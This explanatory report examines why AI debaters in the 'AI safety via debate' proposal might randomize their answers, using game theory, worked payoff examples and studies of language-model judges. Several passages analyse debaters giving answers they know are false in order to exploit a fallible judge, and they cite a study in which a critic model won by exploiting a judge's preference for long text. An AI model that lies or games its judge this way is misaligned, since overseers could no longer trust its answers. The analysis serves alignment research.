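# Mixed strategies over answers in AI debate: uncertainty, hedging or lying

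## What does it mean for a debater to mix over answers?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer the same question and then argue before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. Only the winner earns the reward, so each debater has a reason to show the other's mistakes to a judge who might never have found the answer alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

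A debater may give different answers to the same question on different runs. Over a hundred runs, it may answer A about seventy times and B about thirty. The debater might be unsure, guarding against a judge who makes mistakes, or lying on some of the runs. The record of answers looks the same in all three cases.

### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
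2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess and neither debater expects to overturn. The judge sees only the one line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not all the considerations for and against each place.

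Nobody assigns the debaters a side. Lawyers argue for whoever hired them, but these debaters pick their own answers, and without that freedom the question of mixing would not arise. (In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues did fix one player as honest and the other as a liar. That tests whether honesty wins, but it leaves open which answer a free debater would choose.)

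Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call the second step the answering phase. In their formal model, both debaters commit to an answer at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice. This makes the answering phase a game in its own right.

The answer may be the only part of the game that a user sees. Irving and colleagues note that the game can stop after the answers once training is over, since the debate was there to supply the training signal. The user then sees one answer, drawn from the distribution the debater has learned. No opponent challenges it, and nothing indicates that another run might have produced a different one.

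### Why the honesty claim is about Nash equilibria

The proposal rests on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope, but do not prove, that if this claim is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own). They add that practical systems will only get near an equilibrium.

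A footnote explains why they do not simply speak of optimal play. In a game like chess, the players move in turn and both see the whole board, so a player has a best move that it can make openly. But in some versions of debate, the debaters speak simultaneously. A debater with limited capacity also can't work out everything its opponent might do, so it is somewhat like a card player who can't see the other hand, even though nothing in the debate is hidden.

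The best strategy in these kinds of games can be random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices, and in the only equilibrium each player chooses each move with probability one third. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a probability distribution over choices a mixed strategy. In this report, the choices are candidate answers, and "mixture" means the probability distribution over them.

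So the hope covers mixtures too, and they make it somewhat harder to sustain. If A and B contradict each other, a debater that sometimes answers A and sometimes B must sometimes be wrong. Whether it is still trying to tell the truth depends on what it believed when it gave each answer. Kovařík and Carey avoid the question of motive by defining success by results. Under their strictest definition, a debate promotes truth only if every equilibrium strategy leads only to accurate answers, so a debate fails if a false answer wins even rarely. A weaker definition uses the average error instead.

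Later work states the aim in related ways. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires both debaters to be honest in the game's global equilibrium, and explains this as meaning that no dishonest answer would earn more. The explanation is slightly weaker than the requirement. If a debater mixes a true and a false answer in equilibrium, both earn the same (otherwise the debater would drop one), so the debater is sometimes dishonest even though the false answer doesn't earn more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to be correct on almost all questions.

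*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. A debater in that position doesn't need to randomize to protect itself. But this is a mathematical result about one formally specified protocol, and it doesn't establish that a language model in front of a fallible judge will end up in the same position.

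### Sampling probabilities and credences

The debaters in current experiments are mostly language models, which normally randomize even if nobody wanted a mixed strategy. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes this draw as a weighted lottery. One can find the mixture over answers by running the model many times on the same question and grouping the outputs that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

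A credence is the probability that the debater assigns to an answer being true. The lottery does not directly reveal this credence because, according to *Are language models rational?* (2024), the model's built-in probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief.

Temperature shows how much a model's answer frequencies can differ from its credence. This user-chosen setting sharpens or flattens the probability distribution over answers. Suppose a model gives one-token answers and, at temperature 1, says A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. At temperature 0.5 it says A with probability 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.84. At temperature 2 the probability is √0.7 / (√0.7 + √0.3), or about 0.60. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so at most one of these numbers can be its credence in A. Keeling and Street suggest that temperature 1, the usual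 value in training, may be the undistorted setting. Even then, they argue, nobody has identified a mechanism that would reliably translate credences into answer frequencies.

They also think it unsettled whether language models have credences at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) has since tested models on 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was screening for kidney disease. The models gave 16 different outputs per case, including probability estimates, decisions and bets. For the most capable models, a single hidden number per case predicted these outputs well. Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as a degree of belief that any one output reflects only noisily. The result gives some justification for speaking of what a debater believes, although none of the cases was a debate and good prediction does not prove that there is an inner state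 of confidence.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 70% of the answers given probability 0.7 turn out right. One question can't show this, since its answer is either right or wrong. Good calibration doesn't reveal a credence either. Keeling and Street note, from earlier work, that a model could achieve it by imitating a well-calibrated person.

### A training penalty that also affects the mixture

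Debaters learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, a fixed earlier model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason: a model that pursues a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in that reward. The practice is called KL regularization, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the training objective becomes

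expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the debater's policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β, the regularization strength, sets how much the penalty counts. The divergence is the average, over the debater's own outputs, of the logarithm of π's probability divided by π_ref's. It is zero when the two policies agree.

Suppose the answer is the debater's whole output, and the reference policy says A and B half the time each. A debater that says A 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), which is about 0.082. One that always says A has a divergence of ln(1/0.5), about 0.693. With β at 0.1 and a reward of 1 for winning, the penalties are roughly 0.008 and 0.069. Always saying A would have to raise the probability of winning by about 0.061 to make up for the larger penalty. Otherwise, the debater does better to keep mixing.

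*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods leave out the penalty so that the model can move further from the reference policy. Interpreting a 70/30 split therefore requires knowing how the debater was trained, because some of the split may be left over from that policy.

### Three readings of one mixture

Suppose a debater is asked whether a long mathematical proof is sound, and the judge cannot follow the whole proof. The debater answers "sound" (A) 70% of the time and "flawed" (B) 30% of the time.

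**It is 70% sure of A.** This is true only if the debater has a credence of about 0.7 that the proof is sound and that credence sets the odds of the draw. Some evidence suggests that language models can behave similarly. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled repeated answers from base models, which have only learned to predict text, and grouped the answers by meaning. On questions where the most common answer made up about 70% of the samples, it was right about 70% of the time. The match broke down after reinforcement learning for following instructions, and when models reasoned step by step before answering. Debate training is also reinforcement learning, so the match may not survive it.

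Uncertainty alone also gives a debater no incentive to mix if the judge reliably rewards the truth. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, consider a coin biased towards heads. Someone who wants to predict the next toss correctly should say heads every time, rather than in proportion to the bias. Similarly, a debater that is 70% sure of A would do best to answer A on every run.

**The debater mixes because the judge can be led to reject either answer.** On this reading, the mixture is a hedge. If the debater always gave the same answer, whether "sound" or "flawed", an opponent could learn to give the other one and win by exploiting some weakness in the judge. Mixing makes the debater's answer harder to predict. This explanation requires that the judge's errors leave each answer beatable and that the opponent choose without seeing which answer was drawn. The 70/30 split then depends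 on how the judge errs, and it could stay the same even if the proof turned out to be flawed.

The first condition is realistic enough. In the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, the judge was particularly easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. More recently, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions before a weaker judge. The judge was harder to fool with debate than in training without a critic. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's weakness for long text, and Kenton and colleagues think such exploitation is probably the default unless the rules restrain the players. The critic read each solution before attacking it, so the solver could not have protected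 itself by randomizing, and the experiment leaves open whether debaters hedge.

**It knows that A is true and says B anyway.** The debater is telling a randomized lie if it is almost certain that the proof is sound (A) but calls it flawed (B) on 30% of runs. Whether it is lying depends on what it believes when it answers, so neither the answer frequencies nor the fact that B is false can settle the question. A debater that is honestly mistaken produces the same text.

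More than one reading can hold at once, because uncertainty concerns how confident the debater is, hedging concerns why it randomizes, and lying concerns whether it believes what it says. In Kovařík and Carey's model, for example, debaters observe the true state of the world before answering (imperfect observation appears only as a possible extension), so doubt can't explain a mixture over true and false answers. If such a debater hedges against the judge, it knows that every false answer it draws is false.

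Outside the model, the cases can overlap or look alike. A debater might be 90% sure that the proof is sound and still call it flawed 30% of the time because the judge is easy to mislead. This debater is a little unsure and is also hedging, and whenever it calls the proof flawed, it gives an answer that it considers unlikely. Another debater might be exactly 70% sure that the proof is sound and hedge at 70/30 only because of the judge. Its mixture would then match its credence by coincidence, and a different judge could change the mixture without changing the credence.

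## When would optimal debaters randomize their answers?

A debater trying to win needs to randomize only if a predictable answer would make it more likely to lose. This depends mainly on whether the debaters answer at the same time and on which answers beat which others in front of the judge.

### If the debaters answer in turn

If one debater answers before the other and both see every move, the game resembles chess, and the debaters can find an optimal strategy without randomness by working backwards. The debater who speaks last picks the statement most likely to win. The debater who speaks just before can predict this choice and plan accordingly, and so on back to the first answer. If the judge is partly random, the debaters can do the same calculation with probabilities of winning.

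In the vacation debate, for example, Alice answers first. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, she can win only by naming the best one, because Bob would respond to anything else with something better. She gains nothing by randomizing, since Bob hears her answer before he gives his own.

### If they answer at the same time

Kovařík and Carey show that their simultaneous answering phase can be simplified. After both debaters have answered, only the argument remains, and both see every statement in it. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same expected reward, called the value of the game. A debater that expects both sides to argue optimally can therefore treat the argument that follows each pair of answers as a single number, its value.

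The debater can then choose its answer from a table. Each row is an answer it could give, each column is an answer its opponent could give, and each cell holds the value of the argument that would follow. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that value is the row answer's margin over the column answer, so a margin of 0.4 means the row answer wins 70% of the time and loses 30%.

Kovařík and Carey also randomize who speaks first and treat the debaters equally, which makes the game symmetric. If answer A has a margin of 0.4 over answer B, then B has a margin of −0.4 over A, and any answer has a margin of zero against itself. Neither debater can expect a positive margin in equilibrium, because the other could copy its strategy and get an expected margin of zero.

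### Why two answers are not enough

Suppose the earlier question about the long proof has only two possible answers, "sound" and "flawed", and "sound" has a margin of *m* > 0 over "flawed".

| | Opponent says "sound" | Opponent says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Debater says "sound" | 0 | *m* |
| Debater says "flawed" | −*m* | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, "sound" earns *m* more than "flawed", so both debaters say "sound" on every run, even if the proof is flawed and the judge is wrong. A 70/30 split between these two answers therefore can't be a hedge in the symmetric model. (If *m* is zero, every split does equally well, so the debater still has no need to mix.) For the split to be a hedge, the two labels would have to cover more than two candidate answers, or the rules would have to treat the debaters unequally.

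With more candidates, a debater can still stick to one answer as long as that answer doesn't lose to any other. If no such answer exists, every candidate loses to some other candidate. If we then move repeatedly from a candidate to one that beats it, we must eventually return to an answer we have already passed, because the list of candidates is finite. This gives a cycle of at least three answers, since two answers can't both beat each other.

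Researchers who study language models trained on pairwise human preferences have found the same condition, since responses compete there much as answers do here. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, exact ties aside, an equilibrium without randomness exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, the voting theory term for an option that beats every other. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that without a Condorcet winner, both players must randomize in equilibrium. If one player stuck to a single response, the opponent could choose a response that beats it and get better than an even result.

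However, a cycle somewhere in the table is not enough to make optimal debaters randomize. If the true answer beats every false one, they will always give the true answer, even if the false answers beat each other in a cycle.

### A worked example of a hedge

The following numbers are illustrative. Two debaters both know that a proof is sound, and there are three candidate answers:

- T: the proof is sound.
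- F1: the proof fails at step 5.
- F2: the proof fails at step 30.

T beats F1 with a margin of 0.8, because the judge can follow step 5 and see that it is fine. When both debaters call the proof flawed and argue only about where, the judge slightly prefers the more readable step, so F1 beats F2 with a margin of 0.2. But F2 beats T with a margin of 0.4, possibly because of what Kovařík and Carey call distracting evidence, an objection that sounds plausible and takes longer to answer than to make. If the debate has a length limit, the honest debater may run out of room before clearing up the confusion.

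| | T | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| **F1** | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **F2** | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

An opponent can exploit any debater that always gives the same answer. If the debater always says T, the opponent can always say F2 and win 70% of the debates. F1 beats F2 in the same way, and T beats F1.

To find the equilibrium, write π(a) for the probability that the opponent gives answer a, and u(a) for the expected margin of a against that mixture:

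u(T) = 0.8 π(F1) − 0.4 π(F2)

u(F1) = 0.2 π(F2) − 0.8 π(T)

u(F2) = 0.4 π(T) − 0.2 π(F1)

All three must be zero. If one were positive, a debater could do better by switching to that answer, which is impossible in a symmetric equilibrium. If one were negative, the debaters would drop that answer and settle on the stronger of the other two, but then another answer would beat it. Setting the first line to zero gives π(F2) = 2π(F1), and setting the third to zero gives π(F1) = 2π(T). Since the probabilities sum to 1, the debaters say T with probability 1/7, F1 with 2/7 and F2 with 4/7.

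Both debaters know that the proof is sound, but they say so only one time in seven, less often than if they picked one of the three answers at random. Someone who recorded only "sound" or "flawed" would see a split of about 14/86 and might mistake it for a confident opinion that the proof is flawed.

Answering in turn would remove the randomness from this example but make the outcome worse, because neither debater would say that the proof is sound. The first debater would choose F2, since the best reply to F2 wins by only 0.2, while the best replies to T and F1 win by 0.4 and 0.8. The second debater would then answer F1.

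### Why a stronger true answer can become rarer

Suppose the judge gets better at recognizing that step 5 is fine, so that T beats F1 every time and its margin rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The debaters then say T less often, even though the judge has improved. The first equation becomes π(F2) = 2.5π(F1), the ratio becomes 1 : 2 : 5, and the probability of T falls from 1/7 to 1/8.

This happens because a debater's equilibrium probabilities have to keep its *opponent* indifferent. If the debaters kept the old mixture after the change, T would have a positive expected margin, so an opponent could gain by always answering T. To prevent this, the mixture must contain more of F2, the answer that beats T. In any cycle of three answers, the probability of each one is proportional to the margin between the other two. T's probability therefore depends on the margin between F1 and F2, which are both false.

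Improving the judge on the error that matters also helps only a little at first. If F2's margin over T shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, the probability of T rises only from 1/7 to 2/11, or about 18%. As the margin approaches zero, that probability approaches 20%. But once T has even a slight edge over F2, it beats both false answers and the debaters give it on every run. Someone who monitored only the answers would see very little progress and then a jump.

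### The answer that wins

A user might hope that the debate at least filters the answers, so that the upheld answer is true more often than a sampled one. Suppose both debaters draw independently from the same mixture π. A debater that has answered a wins with probability (1 + u(a))/2. The first debater therefore gives a and wins with probability π(a)(1 + u(a))/2, and the same is true of the second. They can't both win, so the probability that a is the upheld answer is the sum of the two:

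π(a)(1 + u(a)).

This can help away from equilibrium. If the debaters in the example gave each answer one third of the time, T's expected margin would be (0.8 − 0.4)/3, or about 0.13. T would then be upheld in about 38% of debates and would make up 33% of sampled answers.

In equilibrium, the improvement disappears. Every answer that the debaters use has an expected margin of zero, so the formula reduces to π(a), and T wins one debate in seven, as often as a debater gives it. The judge hears real arguments and strongly favors T over F1, but the debaters have already adjusted their answers to how the judge will decide. A user who saw only a sampled answer, with no debate, would get T just as often.

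### Mixing out of indifference

Debaters may also mix because several answers are equally good. Kovařík and Carey found a range of such answers in feature debate, a toy version of the game in which the answer is a number between 0 and 1. Each argument reveals one feature of the world, which the debaters can't misreport. After a fixed number of arguments, the judge calculates the expected answer from the revealed features. A debater loses reward the further its own answer is from this estimate, and gains reward the further its opponent's answer is from it.

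The debater who speaks last has an advantage because the other can't reply. Suppose that optimal argument leaves the judge at 0.3 when the debater with the lower answer speaks last, and at 0.6 when the debater with the higher answer does. According to Lemma 8 of the paper, if the speaking order is random, the optimal answers are all those from 0.3 to 0.6. The proof shows that expected reward depends only on how far each answer lies outside this interval. If one debater answers 0.3 and the other 0.6, whichever speaks last gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.3, so on average they break even. A debater would do equally well by always answering 0.45 or by choosing randomly from the interval, with any distribution.

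A mixture like this doesn't protect the debater from anything. Its probabilities could come from accidents of training, and correcting them would not increase the reward. It can also include inaccurate answers. If the truth is 0.5, an answer of 0.3 is off by 0.2 and still optimal. The interval shrinks to a single point when the speaking order makes no difference, as when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. By contrast, Kovařík and Carey describe a question on which each new argument swings the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the opposite answer. The interval then covers every possible answer.

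The random speaking order also matters for hedging. If the same debater always speaks second, its reward (for answers inside the interval) is the distance between the two answers, so it gains by differing from its opponent, who gains by matching it. Kovařík and Carey note that the second speaker then flips a coin to choose between the two ends of the interval. Because the fixed order treats the debaters unequally, two answers are enough to force a debater to randomize.

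### Do the verdicts of AI judges form cycles?

Whether debaters would need to hedge in practice depends on the judge. Several groups have tested language models that check two texts at a time for inconsistencies, but the results vary a lot with how inconsistency is defined.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, checked whether a judge's preferences were consistent across sets of four and five responses to the same question. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the violation rate was 15.22%. Most violations involved ties, for example when the judge called A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. In that example nothing beats A, so a debater could safely answer A every time. Their method for breaking ties reduced the rate to 4.40%.

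Strict cycles are rarer. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of all triples formed a cycle. The rate varied a lot between documents. A third to a half of them had at least one cycle, depending on the judge, and the worst had a rate of 30.4%, more than the 25% expected from coin flips.

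Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found no strict cycles. They tested six small models on school texts and student essays, showed each pair in both orders, and counted the pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. In up to 4.9% of triples, A beat B and B beat C, but C tied with A. Between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples had the kind of contradiction between ties that Wang and colleagues observed. This treatment of ties probably explains part of the difference from Gupta and Kumar, whose analysis gives every pair a winner.

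Even a strict cycle in the verdicts may not give debaters a reason to mix. Brocai and Becker use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each text has a hidden strength and its probability of winning depends only on the difference between its strength and its opponent's. A judge who fits this model will sometimes produce a cycle by chance, especially among nearly equal texts. But the strongest text has a positive margin over every other one, so the margins never form a cycle. Distinguishing a chance cycle from a real one would require repeating each comparison often enough to estimate its margin. Gupta and Kumar repeated each comparison three times, which is too few to detect a small margin, and they describe the violations as sparse noise rather than systematic bias.

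As *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* makes explicit, what matters is how often no answer beats all the others. The share of cyclic triples is also an imperfect measure of this, because a document's weaker summaries can form several cycles even when one summary beats all the others.

These measurements suggest that debaters would rarely hedge if they chose from ordinary texts. That may not hold in debate, because the judges compared finished texts that nobody had optimized to mislead them. Debaters trained to win would look for answers that a judge gets wrong, like F2 in the example. A more accurate judge may not solve this problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that when pairwise judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, they were more accurate but their preferences were less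 transitive.

### Rules that remove the need to mix

A judge who scores each answer separately and then compares the scores can't produce a cycle. Separate scoring is harder to arrange in a debate, because what the judge hears about an answer depends on who is attacking it.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies judges who commit to a rule in advance. In one version, each debater argues for a fixed side and doesn't know what evidence the other has. The judge announces a ranking of all possible moves and favors whichever debater makes the higher-ranked one. Each debater then does best by playing its highest-ranked available move, without randomizing. A public ranking of answers would also remove the need to randomize, but it would not necessarily favor the truth. Heckett and Conitzer's ranking is random, and it helps the judge only because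 the side with more evidence is more likely to have a highly ranked piece.

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* is more ambitious, since it is meant to make honesty a dominant strategy. Only Alice answers the yes-or-no question, so there is no simultaneous answering phase. She breaks her claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. Bob first checks whether small errors in these labels could overturn her conclusion. If they could, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities the protocol prescribes, and the process repeats on that sub-claim until it reaches something a human can judge directly.

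Suppose Alice's claim is true if most published papers support it, and she says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she must have mislabeled at least a sixth of all papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she listed, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a mislabeled one. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single mistake could reverse the majority, and she would lose for relying on a fragile argument.

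More generally, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d in a single run, where ρ is the limit on sensitivity and d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1/64, and at that rate it would take about 293 independent runs to reach a 99% chance of catching a false answer. An honest Alice wins every run whatever Bob does. Bob has to randomize where he checks, rather than which answer he asserts, because Alice could hide her mistakes wherever she knew he wouldn't look.

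Alice could still randomize even though honesty is a dominant strategy. Honesty is always among her best strategies, but if Bob checks carelessly and never finds a mistake, a false answer also wins every time, and she is indifferent between the two. She has an incentive to be honest on every run only if Bob checks carefully enough to catch some false answers.

The result also rests on strong assumptions. The parties must agree in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims, and that rule must give the right answer whenever the sub-claims are right. Each step needs a breakdown that isn't too sensitive to errors, and Alice must be able to find it and solve the sub-problems. The proof also treats human judgment as an oracle whose verdict on the simplest claims is correct by definition. The theorem doesn't cover a judge who is misled by a distracting objection, as in the example with F2, if the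 mistake also affects those simplest claims.

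## Do the probabilities express the debater's own uncertainty?

In the three-answer example, both debaters knew that the proof was sound but said so only one time in seven. Their probabilities came from the margins between the answers, not from doubt about the proof. Game theorists have interpreted such probabilities in several ways. Most of these interpretations involve uncertainty about which move a player will make, and it is usually the opponent who is uncertain.

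### Whose uncertainty does a mixed strategy describe?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern thought of a mixed strategy as a deliberate choice of odds that conceals the player's move. Milchtaich (2020), in *Best-Response Equilibrium*, explains that an opponent can't find out the move in advance because the player doesn't know it either. Learning the odds wouldn't help the opponent, since in equilibrium it is already playing a best response to them. A debater that randomizes this way doesn't know its next answer until it draws one, but it may be certain about the proof.

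Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, call deliberate randomization the naive interpretation of a mixed strategy. They object that people who randomize on purpose usually want to influence someone. A tax authority that audits at random wants taxpayers to know its policy, and it cares how likely an audit is. A player in a mixed equilibrium, however, is indifferent to the odds it uses. In the three-answer example, a debater facing the equilibrium mixture breaks even with any answer and any odds, so its own reward gives it no reason to choose 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

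The probabilities could also describe a population in which each player always makes the same move, with the mixture giving the share of players who make each one. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that this interpretation could fit animals or even flowers, but that it requires an account of the forces that keep the shares in place. In the three-answer example, those forces might be too weak. A debater that always says the proof is sound breaks even against the equilibrium population and against copies of itself, so nothing would drive such copies out if they began to spread.

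In 1973, John Harsanyi showed how choices can look random although nobody randomizes. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and one debater wins if their answers match while the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each debater gives each answer half the time. Now give each debater a small private bonus for saying A, which varies from debate to debate and is equally likely to be any number between −0.1 and 0.1. If the opponent says A half the time, both answers are equally likely to win, so the debater says A whenever its bonus is positive, which is half the time.

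Each debater now has a definite reason for every answer, but its opponent can't see the bonus and still faces 50/50 odds. Those odds would be the same if the bonus were a hundred times smaller. They express the opponent's uncertainty about the debater's private reasons. Harsanyi's purification theorem extends this reasoning to the equilibria of almost all finite games, provided that the players' private differences are independent.

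Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that deliberate choices depend on factors that the players consider irrelevant. They also find the resulting behavior fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how likely he is to make each decision and upset everyone else's expectations. They add that anyone who uses this interpretation should name the hidden factors, which few people do. For a language model, one plausible factor is the first few randomly drawn words of its reasoning, which may commit it to an answer that it then gives without further randomness.

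In Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's (1995) interpretation, a debater picks one answer, and the probabilities are its opponent's beliefs about that choice. The debater in the three-answer example could give the same false answer in every debate, as long as its opponent continued to assign the answers probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Osborne and Rubinstein object that such an equilibrium predicts very little, because it requires only that each player make some move that is optimal given these beliefs. A user would learn almost nothing from the equilibrium about how often the debater tells the truth.

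In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Ariel Rubinstein (1991) argues that game theorists define a strategy as a plan of action but don't use the term consistently with that definition, which causes confusion. He prefers to think of an equilibrium strategy as a plan together with the considerations that make it optimal. The probability of 4/7 on one false answer would then describe both what a debater will do and why neither debater can do better.

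*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Reny and Robson, 2004) combines concealment with Harsanyi's approach. In its model, each player privately assigns a probability to the opponent finding out the player's mixed strategy. Players who assign different probabilities may choose different odds, and almost all of them strictly prefer the odds they choose. An equilibrium mixture then combines the player's deliberate randomization with the opponent's uncertainty about which odds the player is using. Reny and Robson show that some of the randomization must be deliberate whenever the best replies among the moves in use form a cycle. They do in the three-answer example, so this account supports describing that mixture as a hedge.

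None of these interpretations treats the mixture as the player's own credence about a question outside the game, such as whether a proof is sound. The truth of an answer affects the equilibrium only through the margins. Two debaters with opposite beliefs about the proof would have the same equilibrium mixture if they expected the same margins.

### A debater that is 60% sure

However, a debater's credences can affect its margins, so an uncertain debater might still mix answers in proportion to its credences. The following illustrative case is a fair test of this possibility because the judge is good and both debaters have the same evidence.

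Exactly one of three answers, A, B and C, is true. Both debaters have a credence of 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C. If only one debater gives the true answer, the judge upholds it 90% of the time. If both answers are false, each is equally likely to win.

In a debate between A and B, A's margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if A is true, −0.8 if B is true, and zero if C is true. With credences of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, A's expected margin over B is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. In general, the expected margin of one answer over another is 0.8 times the difference between their credences.

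| | Opponent says A | Opponent says B | Opponent says C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater says A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Debater says B | −0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Debater says C | −0.40 | −0.16 | 0 |

Whatever the opponent says, A does better than B by 0.24 and better than C by 0.40. Both debaters therefore answer A on every run, even though each thinks there is a 40% chance that A is false.

Suppose one debater gave the answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while its opponent always said A. Its expected margin would be 0.3 × (−0.24) + 0.1 × (−0.40) = −0.112, so it would win only about 44% of its debates. It would also give the true answer less often, with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, compared with 0.6 for always saying A. Psychologists call this probability matching, and people often do something similar in experiments, even when always betting on the most likely outcome would win them more.

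A better judge wouldn't make the debaters mix. If the judge upholds a true answer over a false one with probability *q*, the margin is (2*q* − 1) times the difference in credence. A is the best answer for any *q* above one half, although the incentive to choose it weakens as *q* approaches one half. At one half, the debaters are indifferent between all the answers.

The frequencies also don't track changes in credence well. A debater whose credence in A rises from 0.6 to 0.99 still answers A on every run. But if its credences shift to 0.44 in A and 0.46 in B, it always answers B. Someone who read the answer frequencies as credences would miss the large change and greatly overestimate the small one.

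### Rewards that would reproduce the credences

The debater always gives the likeliest answer because its expected reward is linear in its answer probabilities. If it earns 1 for a true answer and nothing for a false one, its expected reward is

0.6 π(A) + 0.3 π(B) + 0.1 π(C).

Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises this by 0.003, no matter how much probability A already has, so the debater does best by giving A all of it. The same argument applies to any reward that is linear in accuracy. The debater could mix answers without losing reward only if they were exactly tied for most likely.

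A different reward can make the debater reproduce its credences exactly. Suppose that answer *a* earns the logarithm of the debater's credence in it, *c*(*a*), and that training adds an entropy bonus. Entropy is the average of −ln π(*a*) over the debater's own answers, and it grows as the answers become more varied. With the bonus at weight 1, the objective is

Σ π(*a*) ln *c*(*a*) + entropy of π.

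This equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the credences, so it reaches its maximum of zero only when π matches the credences. In the example, always saying A scores ln 0.6, or about −0.51. Giving each answer a third of the time scores about −0.24, and giving them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time scores zero.

If either the reward or the weight of the entropy bonus in this objective changes, the debater still mixes, but its probabilities no longer match its credences. With a weight of 0.5, the best probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%, and with a weight of 2 they are about 47%, 33% and 19%. With a weight of 1 but a reward equal to the credence instead of its logarithm, they are about 43%, 32% and 26%. To recover the credences, a reader would have to know the reward and the weight and work backwards.

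Ordinary pretraining, which teaches a language model to predict text, also rewards the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually appeared. If A, B and C are correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a model that gives them those probabilities scores about −0.90 on average. A more confident model that gives them 80%, 15% and 5% scores about −1.00.

Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why base models' sampled answers were calibrated in their experiments. Suppose a model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could improve its predictions by slightly lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They then assume, with only partial theoretical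 support, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

To make such an adjustment, the model must be able to tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is harder if the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning it has yet to write. The prediction fits their tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, in which the match no longer held when the models reasoned step by step.

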